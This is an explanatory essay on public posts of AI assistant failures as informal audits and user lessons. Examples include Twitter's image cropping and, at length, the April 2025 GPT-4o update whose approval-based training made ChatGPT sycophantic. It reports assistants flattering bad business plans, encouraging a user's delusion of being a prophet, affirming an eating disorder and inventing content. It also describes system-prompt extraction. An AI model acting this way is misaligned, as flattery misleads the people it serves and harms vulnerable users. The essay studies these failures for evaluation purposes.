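# Public demonstrations of AI assistant flaws as informal audits and as lessons for users

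## What a lay demonstration is and the two jobs it is asked to do

AI assistants are conversational programs that run on large language models; the best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users often post screenshots and videos of them failing. In the spring of 2025, a Reddit user wrote about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". According to the post's title, a favourite example of the blogger Willison (2025), ChatGPT had called the idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. *AI is not your friend* (Bownds, 2025) reposts a passage from The Atlantic in which Mike Caulfield quotes ChatGPT's reply that the plan was "not just smart—it's genius". Many similar posts followed, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew the update that had caused the flattery.

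A lay demonstration is a screenshot, clip or film in which someone without a testing role publicly shows an assistant failing. People claim that such posts expose faults so that developers can fix them, and that they teach viewers to be more careful. People can make both claims for a single post. VentureBeat reported on a Reddit user who complained that ChatGPT had started "sucking up" to people, and who said it now confirmed every negative thought of a friend with relationship troubles. The complaint reports a fault by describing how the assistant's behavior had changed. Clément Delangue, who heads the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, then reposted it as a warning to everyone about the risk of manipulation.

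A post's value as an audit depends on how much a developer can infer from it about whether the fault is real, how common it is and what causes it. The post works as a lesson only if it makes a lasting change in how much viewers rely on assistants.

### Audits and lessons

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named the informal practice in which users detect, discuss and test a system's faults during ordinary use. In one such everyday audit, a few dozen Reddit members might paste the same silly business plan into their own accounts and compare the replies. The paper divides the process into four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people form and test hypotheses, and ideally someone fixes it. Posting a single screenshot covers only the first two stages.

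A formal audit starts from a plan, with chosen inputs, repeated runs, a comparison and a stated measure. A team might send an assistant 200 business plans, half of them hopeless, ten times each, and count how often it praises the hopeless ones. The failure rate is that count as a share of the attempts, which a screenshot can't show. Everyday users have the context of real use instead. Shen and colleagues argue that formal auditors often miss serious faults because some only appear when people use a system in settings that its makers did not foresee.

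The fault in the business-plan post is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the merits do not warrant it. Accurate praise for a good plan is not sycophancy. Posters also catch assistants in confabulation, which means stating invented content as fact, as when an assistant describes the guitar solo in a recording it never processed. Anyone with the recording can check that description, but sycophancy is seldom so easy to check.

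Judging a post as a lesson requires different terms, perception and influence. Perception is how a user rates an assistant, for example three out of seven for objectivity. Influence is how far the assistant moves the user's beliefs, intentions or choices, whatever the rating. For example, an assistant has influenced a user who starts a chat half ready to apologise after a quarrel and ends it sure of being in the right. The distinction matters in practice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both and found that the labels changed perception but not influence.

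Over-reliance is accepting an assistant's advice when it is wrong, as an investor in the stick business would. A demonstration that teaches users to avoid this can also lead them to under-reliance, which is rejecting advice when it is right. For example, someone who has watched a clip of a chatbot miscounting letters might then ignore its correct warning that two medicines should not be taken together.

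### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking ChatGPT the same question several times can therefore produce different answers. Even setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero does not make commercial services fully repeatable, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

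How much this matters varies by model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) reports an experiment in which models simulated the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each from the same prompt. On one survey item, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 for consistency and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97, where 1 means the ten runs agree perfectly. Averages over many questions are steadier. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, the development team ran every benchmark three times, and almost nine in ten results varied by less than a point. The benchmark that varied most had only 100 questions. A screenshot shows a single reply to a single question, so a viewer can't tell from it whether the model gives that reply once in a hundred attempts or every time.

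Screenshots also leave out text that the model received. A system prompt contains instructions that a company, or anyone who builds on its model, places before the user's first message. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different system prompts. Without any special prompt, its answers matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. A prompt that put accuracy first lowered this to 54.8%, and one that put agreement first raised it to 89.5%. The gap widened when they repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, with accuracy at 81.9% under the accuracy-first prompt and 8.7% under the agreement-first one. Anyone can therefore stage a flattering exchange by adding an instruction that the screenshot doesn't show.

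Stored memory can have a similar effect even when no one stages it. Many assistants keep notes on a user and insert them before new questions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then had models answer personal-advice questions with and without a profile based on each person's conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

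A larger test at Meta, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used synthetic users and counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or at least a qualification. Putting a matching profile directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a different user's profile had little effect. A viewer who tries a posted prompt in a fresh account may well get a less agreeable answer than the poster did, even if both report their results honestly.

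The name on the screen also doesn't show which model answered. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o under that one name in the year to May 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also tests candidate versions on small groups of users, so two people can ask "ChatGPT" the same question on the same afternoon and reach different models. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version, Futurism described a new viral post in which ChatGPT pushed back against a scheme to match spare jar lids with other people's jars. Futurism judged from the post that the repair seemed to have worked, at least to some degree, but that inference also rests on a single reply.

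### How training on approval can reward agreement

Training partly explains why AI assistants flatter users. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers collect its answers to prompts, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scores come from human approval, given by raters who choose between pairs of answers or by users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI acknowledged when it explained the 2025 update that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can favour more agreeable answers.

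Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a model more sycophantic. Developers first fit a reward model to the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the wider the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the assistant towards high scores while keeping it close to its starting point. In the idealised case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

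Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model endorses it 30% of the time before training. If every endorsement scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of about 2.7 and its share rises to roughly 54%. If corrections score one point more, the share falls to about 14%. Real scores vary within each group, but when training changes the model only slightly, whether endorsement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average score.

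Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models favor endorsing or correcting a user's false belief. For each question that contained such a belief, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and compared the average scores. Endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They also used the reward model to select the best answer from increasingly large batches. This made sycophancy more frequent on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and less frequent on the others, as the theory predicts.

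That leaves a majority of prompts on which approval favoured the truth, and human choices are equally mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three collections of human preferences. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreeable answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the collection with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The claim that people reward flattery and so models learn to flatter is too strong.

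The one exception was invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. When users made these, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters in another collection, Community Alignment, slightly disfavoured it, so the preference for agreement depends on who is rating and what they are rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, so it is not known how much sycophancy the preference would produce.

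### Why sycophancy is hard to demonstrate

Sycophancy is also hardest to prove in personal matters. The stick business is an easy case because almost nobody thinks it is a good idea. When someone asks an assistant whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, viewers have no correct answer to compare the reply with. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that many of the things people now discuss with chatbots are like this, and that sycophancy may do more damage in such cases.

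A tester can partly get around this problem by describing the same conflict twice, once from each side, and checking whether the assistant tells both parties that they did nothing wrong. Naveed and Fain ran a published set of such paired disputes. Testers can use this method without deciding who was right, but it requires two conversations, and a typical post shows only one.

Specialists do not agree on what to look for either. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they differed widely on which behaviours qualify. They reliably recognised open flattery and unwarranted praise, but were divided about softened feedback and avoided criticism, which users are also least likely to screenshot. This disagreement carries over into measurement.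 One benchmark, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while another, which looks at advice and interpersonal situations, ranks it as the least.

In ordinary use, only the user being flattered sees the flattering reply, and that user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistant was honest. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people either discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails, each with one version of the assistant. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it had held up best against pressure in separate benchmark tests. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports a similar result from experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and more trustworthy.

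Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the measurement methods they reviewed explicitly recorded how humans perceive a sycophantic reply. Rehani and colleagues have since built a questionnaire to do this. In two of their studies, nearly 600 people read strangers' conversations with a chatbot and gave higher sycophancy scores to the chatbots that the researchers had set up to flatter. The audience of a lay demonstration also reads someone else's conversation, which gives it an advantage over the person in the chat in noticing sycophancy. Outsiders can still be charmed, since the readers who found a chatbot more excited about the conversation also tended to view it more favourably.

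## How users audited search, image and moderation systems before chatbots

Long before ChatGPT, users were finding faults in search engines, photo apps and review sites. Shen and colleagues based their idea of everyday auditing on 15 such cases. The term covers both one person reporting an odd search result and thousands of people testing a system together, and some of those people may be experts.

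Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, was doing a routine Google search when she saw an advert linking her name with an arrest record. One advert could have been a coincidence, so she searched for many Black-sounding names and compared the adverts statistically with those for other names. Shen and colleagues call this comparison-based auditing. In instance-based auditing, a single example is enough to show a fault. The programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", which the app should never do, however rarely. The same distinction applies to chatbots. One invented description of a guitar solo is enough to show a fault, but showing that an assistant habitually flatters people requires comparing many replies.

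Two of the cases Shen and colleagues examined in depth concern review sites. In one, small business owners suspected from about 2011 that Yelp was hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's own forums and suggested other explanations, such as a filter that removed reviews from people with no profile picture and few friends on the site. Some reviewers visited businesses and left reviews just to see whether the reviews stayed visible. The dispute drew wide publicity and led to lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence.

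On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum, so each tried different combinations of marks alone and warned others in the text of their reviews. A researcher who had noticed the same thing by chance later confirmed it with a formal audit, and Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. The case got little attention even though the guests were right. Business owners' complaint about Yelp spread much further though they never proved it, which suggests that the spread of a complaint is poor evidence that it is true.

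Fixes do not always last, either. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation tool from assigning stereotyped genders to professions, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages.

### Twitter's image cropping, from viral posts to a statistical test

The best-documented case is Twitter's cropping of large pictures for previews. From 2018, a model trained on eye-tracking data chose which part to show. It gave each point on a grid a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people are to look there first. The software then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point.

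In September 2020 a researcher, Colin Madland, posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, whom Zoom's software had erased from the picture. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white, even after he swapped the two sides of the picture. Other users then tested their own pictures. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) describes a test by the programmer Tony Arcieri, who put Barack Obama at one end of a very tall picture and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever man was on top. Users had shared the test more than 76,000 times when PetaPixel covered it in *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

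Some of the testing that followed was careful. To test the theory that McConnell's red tie was affecting the crop, someone swapped the ties, and the crop still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer said in the discussion that the cropping system didn't use face recognition. Shen and colleagues treat this collective testing as the great strength of the case, and it did rule out some explanations. But users chose their own pictures and shared the striking results, so the tests could not show how often the model favored white faces.

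Two small tests with planned samples did not find that the crop favoured lighter faces. Within days of the first posts, the researcher Vinay Prabhu tweeted 92 pictures pairing faces from a public set of standardised portraits. Twitter cropped to the Black face in 52 of them, Gizmodo reported. In January 2021 Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, three master's students in Bern, tested 30 pairs of computer-generated faces and described the experiment in *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*. The lighter face won 14 times and the darker face 14 times, with two inconsistent results. Thirty pairs are too few to support the title's claim, and Twitter did not begin testing a replacement for the crop until March. Even with 92 pictures, chance alone can move the result by about ten percentage points either way.

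Twitter's own first test had a similar weakness. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) disclosed that the company had tested the system before launch with 200 trials for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test of the cropping model for the company. They joined two celebrity photographs from Wikidata side by side, each drawn at random from a different group, and recorded which person the model's highest-scoring point fell on. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six possible pairings of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as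 distances from an even split, which work out to the model choosing women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. The random draws add an uncertainty of only about one percentage point, but that margin doesn't account for the choice of photographs, which all showed celebrities and included only 213 of white women.

Someone who saw only the Obama picture might have wrongly expected the white face to win nearly every time, partly because of how the software chose. It always took the single highest-scoring point, so if two faces scored almost the same, the one slightly ahead won every time anyone uploaded that picture. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias (argmax is the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value). A thousand people repeating the Obama test would therefore learn that the result is stable, but they would still have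 tested only one pair of faces.

The layout of the picture also mattered. Prabhu returned to the question with two colleagues, Whaley and Birhane, and rebuilt the format of the viral post: very tall pictures with a face at each end and white space between. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* reports that, for some pairings, the cropping favoured white faces far more than Twitter's test had found.

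| Pairing | Yee and colleagues: 10,000 random pairs, side by side | Prabhu and colleagues: 500 pictures in the viral format |
|---|---|---|
| White women chosen over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White women chosen over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |
| White men chosen over Black men | 52% | 59% |

Both tests found the smallest racial gap in pictures of two men, like the one in the viral post, and a much larger gap in pictures of two women. The post was right about the direction of the gap, but its format probably made the effect look larger than it was in other pictures.

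Nobody has fully explained the bias. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately before comparing the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women shrank, while the preference for women over men remained. They suggest that lighter skin stood out against the mostly dark backgrounds, noting that Prabhu's first test, on white backgrounds, had favoured Black faces. But his later test used the same set of portraits with white space between them and found the opposite, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Prabhu and colleagues warn that small changes to lighting, background or proportions could shift the results in almost any direction. Given the same picture of Obama and McConnell, Google's cropping tool would have chosen Obama, and Apple's model would have focused on McConnell's red tie.

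Users had also complained that Twitter cropped photos of women to focus on their bodies. The complaint first arose in January 2019, when a preview cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them, but few people noticed. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of each sex and found at most three in each group where the crop was not on the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. They concluded that the model probably had no built-in tendency to crop women this way.

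Prabhu and colleagues noticed that many of the photos that had prompted complaints came from red-carpet events, with company logos on the wall behind. They collected 336 full-length pictures of women at such events, and Twitter's system cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body. The highest-scoring point in these pictures often lay on a logo or an accessory. Google's and Apple's models kept the face in nearly all of the same photos. The rate applies only to pictures of this type, but women who posted them had a real problem that a general sample almost missed. This is good evidence for Shen and colleagues' argument that users find faults that formal audits overlook.

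Twitter acted before it had any of these measurements. In October 2020 it said its analyses had not shown bias, and in the same post it promised to rely less on automatic cropping. By May 2021 it was showing standard photos in full. Yee and colleagues had argued that even with perfectly equal rates, a model would still be deciding how people appear in their own posts. Twitter agreed that this decision was "best made by people" and did not justify the change by the size of the disparity.

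### How people search for faults

Most everyday audits begin by accident, so researchers usually learn of them only after they have spread. To watch the process from the start, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) recruited 23 people with deliberately varied backgrounds for *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*. In an hour-long interview, each person thought aloud while searching Google Images, first for subjects where the researchers expected bias, such as a librarian, a thug or a wedding, and then for anything they liked. For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of suspicious results on any platform. Some of them then met in four small workshops to examine a selection of the reports.

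The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. The researchers paid $5 a report, up to $30 per person, and encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure of. The reports are therefore suspicions, and the study did not measure how many were correct.

Some participants looked for patterns. One typed "nagging" and noticed that the search box kept suggesting "wife". Another saw that Facebook offered "beautiful" as a ready-made reaction only on stories that showed a woman or a pet. The grid of pictures in Google Images made patterns easier to see, since one wedding from a different culture made it obvious that all the others were Western. Participants also started from biases they already knew about. One searched for "maid" after thinking of *The Help*, a film about Black domestic workers, and another tried "gamer" because she and her partner had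 talked about how few women were in that community.

Personal experience helped participants see what others missed. A bisexual participant noticed that the wedding pictures lacked female couples, and one who described herself as plus-size noticed that photos of groups left out larger people. Personal experience also made participants disagree. In the results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while others saw too few skin tones. Some participants used the search results themselves to judge whether the results were fair. Seven of them thought results should reflect the real world, assumed that they did, and then drew conclusions about the world from them. One noticed that a search showed mostly women and concluded that the field must be predominantly female.

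This weakness matters more for sycophancy, because a person who already thinks their plan is good will see a chatbot's praise as accurate, just as those participants did the pictures. DeVos and colleagues found that group discussion could help, because people questioned each other's reports. In one workshop, a participant wondered whether a supposedly biased set of earring pictures was simply an advert from a company that sold that style.

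### Turning twenty labels into an audit

Even a group of observant users sees only a small part of what a system does. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool to extend one person's judgement to thousands of cases. They tried it on Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is and that newspapers such as The New York Times have used to help moderate readers' comments.

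The user, whom the researchers call an auditor, first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and acceptable, where people are most likely to disagree. IndieLabel then trains a personal model on these ratings. This takes about 30 seconds, according to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

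Twenty ratings are enough because the tool also uses other people's ratings. Its data keep each earlier rater's labels separate instead of averaging them. The tool uses collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, which is based on the idea that people who agreed about some items will probably agree about others. If an auditor's 20 ratings resemble those of raters who were relaxed about swearing but strict about insults to disabled people, the model predicts that the auditor would rate the remaining comments in much the same way as those raters. It then fills in a label for every comment in the dataset.

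The auditor next picks a topic, such as all comments that contain certain words, and sees a chart of where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted labels. The user's opinion is the standard for judging the scores. The auditor reads individual comments where the scores and labels disagree, chooses examples and writes notes for the developer. Reading the comments is important because a predicted label can be wrong about the auditor's actual opinion. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

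Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already reported and some that had received less attention. Perspective gave low scores to veiled hate that spreads stigma, and high scores to slurs that the groups they once targeted have reclaimed. It also flagged too many comments that merely discussed subjects such as race or sexual assault.

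Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it never belonged in their community. A developer could use a larger sample to find out how many people hold each view, but not which view is correct.

In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version of the tool. Other researchers have studied user-led audits in companies, in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). For *WeAudit* (2025), researchers had 45 users audit an image generator. Educators have also begun to teach auditing to young people.

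### What users do besides reporting

Many people who run into a fault never report it. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) gathered 96 documented cases of algorithmic harm and sorted the 169 responses in them by what people were trying to achieve.

Some users protect themselves from a system's flaws without changing the system. One person who expected Google Images to show only straight couples typed "lesbian wedding" from the start. Amazon drivers whose AI cameras penalized them unfairly began braking twice at stop signs, once for the camera and once to see the road.

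Other users responded by putting pressure on whoever runs the system. Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps at the same moment to fake a shortage and raise fares. Business owners sent almost 700 complaints about Yelp to the US Federal Trade Commission. Students in Britain and elsewhere protested against exam grades set by an algorithm, and those grades were then replaced with teachers' grades.

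DeVrio and colleagues also describe responses that make people better able to act later, such as everyday auditing, background research and group chats where delivery riders swap advice. They did not assess which responses worked, and their collection includes only documented ones. They note that the work falls mostly on groups the systems already harm.

Users' protective responses hide faults from developers. The user who typed "lesbian wedding" got better pictures without complaining to Google. Someone who has learned to tell a chatbot "be brutally honest" may likewise have solved the problem without reporting it. Public posts therefore come from the minority who chose to complain, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many people noticed a fault.

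### What a personalised assistant takes away

Twitter's cropping system was unusually easy to audit. The same picture always produced the same crop, so the person who swapped the ties could see whether that one change affected the result. A chatbot's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same, so someone who changes one detail of a business plan and sees the praise disappear has to run both versions many times to learn whether the detail caused it. Repeating a prompt is still more informative than repeating the Obama picture was, because each new reply helps estimate how often the chatbot fails.

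Twitter users also shared one interface, so posting a picture ran the test publicly. They could then discuss the result underneath it. Business owners on Yelp had forums, but Booking.com guests had to work separately, as chatbot users do. Conversations with an assistant are private, and others see them on Reddit or X only as screenshots. Those readers can comment, but they can't watch the system produce the reply, and their own accounts may be running a different version.

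IndieLabel depends on Perspective giving each comment one score, and on thousands of comments that many raters have already labeled. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so researchers would have to collect replies and have people rate them before the method could predict what anyone else would think.

The cropping tool's input was also visible, since it was the picture itself, and anyone could copy, edit and repost it. A chatbot's reply may depend on a stored profile or on earlier messages that the poster left out. Search engines and video feeds also adapt to their users, so this difficulty existed before chatbots. In one of DeVos and colleagues' workshops, participants examined a report that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos by and for men. Before deciding whether this was bias, they wanted to know the user's age and gender, whether personalised adverts were on, whether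 the browser was in private mode, and what the person usually searched for. To judge a chatbot's reply, they would also need the system prompt, which most users have never seen.

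## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that users exposed as flattering

ChatGPT users took only a weekend in April 2025 to show that an update had made the assistant flatter people. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI published little else about the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

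People started posting examples almost at once. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged it. Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, recounts the cafe exchange.

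The cereal reply could pass for ordinary politeness, so it would take many more like it to show a habit of flattery. The reply to the self-declared god shows a flaw even if it happened only once, because an assistant should never encourage someone who may be having a delusion. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a similar case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations that celebrated hunger.

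Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Altman wrote on Tuesday that the company had finished the rollback for free users and hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published the same day, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a much fuller account on 2 May.

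Users correctly noticed the flattery, but many misidentified its cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the system prompt before and after the Sunday change. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". Many people blamed the first instruction, with some reason, since an OpenAI employee had just written that the original system prompt had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) later added a correction to *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt only reduced the flattery while OpenAI replaced the model.

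### What OpenAI's checks had shown

To make the update, engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Staff called the version they eventually chose HH, and it went through four kinds of checks before release.

Offline evaluations run a model on prepared sets of prompts. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI says the results "generally looked good". None of the evaluations that informed the release decision tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The gap was odd because OpenAI had already stated in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic, the company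 that makes Claude, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

Safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. These tests would not have caught the model flattering a well-meaning user about a bad business plan.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving candidate versions to a small number of users and comparing how each group responded. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

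The only warning came from OpenAI's staff. Experienced employees chat with each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Whichever account is right, OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because users in the A/B test had liked it, and it later called this "the wrong call".

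Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and AI researchers build their careers on improving scores. A tester's unease has no score, so it is easy to discount when nearly every other signal has improved.

### How users' clicks entered training

OpenAI had long collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. For this update, it added them as an extra reward signal in training, alongside signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

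That can happen even when no signal is faulty on its own. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight, the honest reply comes out 0.7 points ahead. If it carries only 60%, the honest reply falls 0.2 points behind, and training starts to favour flattery. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks and that GPT-4o could then get high scores from it too easily, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

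It is unclear how much the clicks contributed to the fault. OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" that several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, may have combined to cause it, though each had looked beneficial alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

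Training can also produce sycophancy without relying on people's approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. The largest single increase generally came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. One kind, accepting the way a user has framed a question, was already common in models that had only learned to predict text. These results are consistent with OpenAI's account, which is about why one version was worse than the last, but they suggest that removing the thumbs-up signal would leave a good deal of sycophancy in place.

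### Why the clicks and the posts disagreed

The feedback from users' clicks conflicted with the feedback in their public posts. People who tried the model in the A/B test liked it, but those who wrote about it publicly objected to the flattery that clicks had helped to produce.

Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, compared the episode to New Coke, the reformulated cola that did well in taste tests but angered customers when it replaced the original. Piper suggested that people probably prefer a flattering answer when they see it beside a plainer one, but hate it when every answer flatters them. The journalist Sharon Goldman describes a similar experience of her own in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). When she asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline, it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until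 she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her if her ideas were second-rate. A thumbs-up at the first compliment would have recorded only her enjoyment. The return figures fit this explanation less well, because users who had tired of the praise should have come back less often, but HH's users came back more often.

Who judges the answer also matters. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A user who clicks thumbs-up is usually rating a reply about their own essay or quarrel. The person who asked about the cereal cafe had invented a bad idea on purpose, so neither they nor the readers of the post had any pride at stake, and they all knew what an honest answer would be.

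Finally, the users who clicked and the users who posted may have been different people. Nobody has published how many users disliked the update, and the complaints came from those who cared enough to post. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate, in which case both the clicks and the posts could have been accurate.

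### How much credit the posts deserve

OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", but it did not say that the posts caused the rollback. It says it spent the two days after release watching early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. User feedback could mean screenshots on X, thumbs-down clicks or both, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the posts from that of the other signals.

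There is a reasonable case that the public complaints mattered. Testers' doubts had not stopped the launch, and usage data from the A/B test had favoured it, so the complaints were the most obvious new evidence that weekend. But a full release produces far more usage data than a small test, and those data may have looked bad by Sunday. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had flattered users deliberately and reversed course only because of the backlash. He disagrees and attributes the episode to mistakes in training and evaluation.

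The posts probably did more to make OpenAI explain itself. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, thought the first explanation was thin but found it notable that OpenAI had published one at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. The second explanation gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of how the company decides to release a model.

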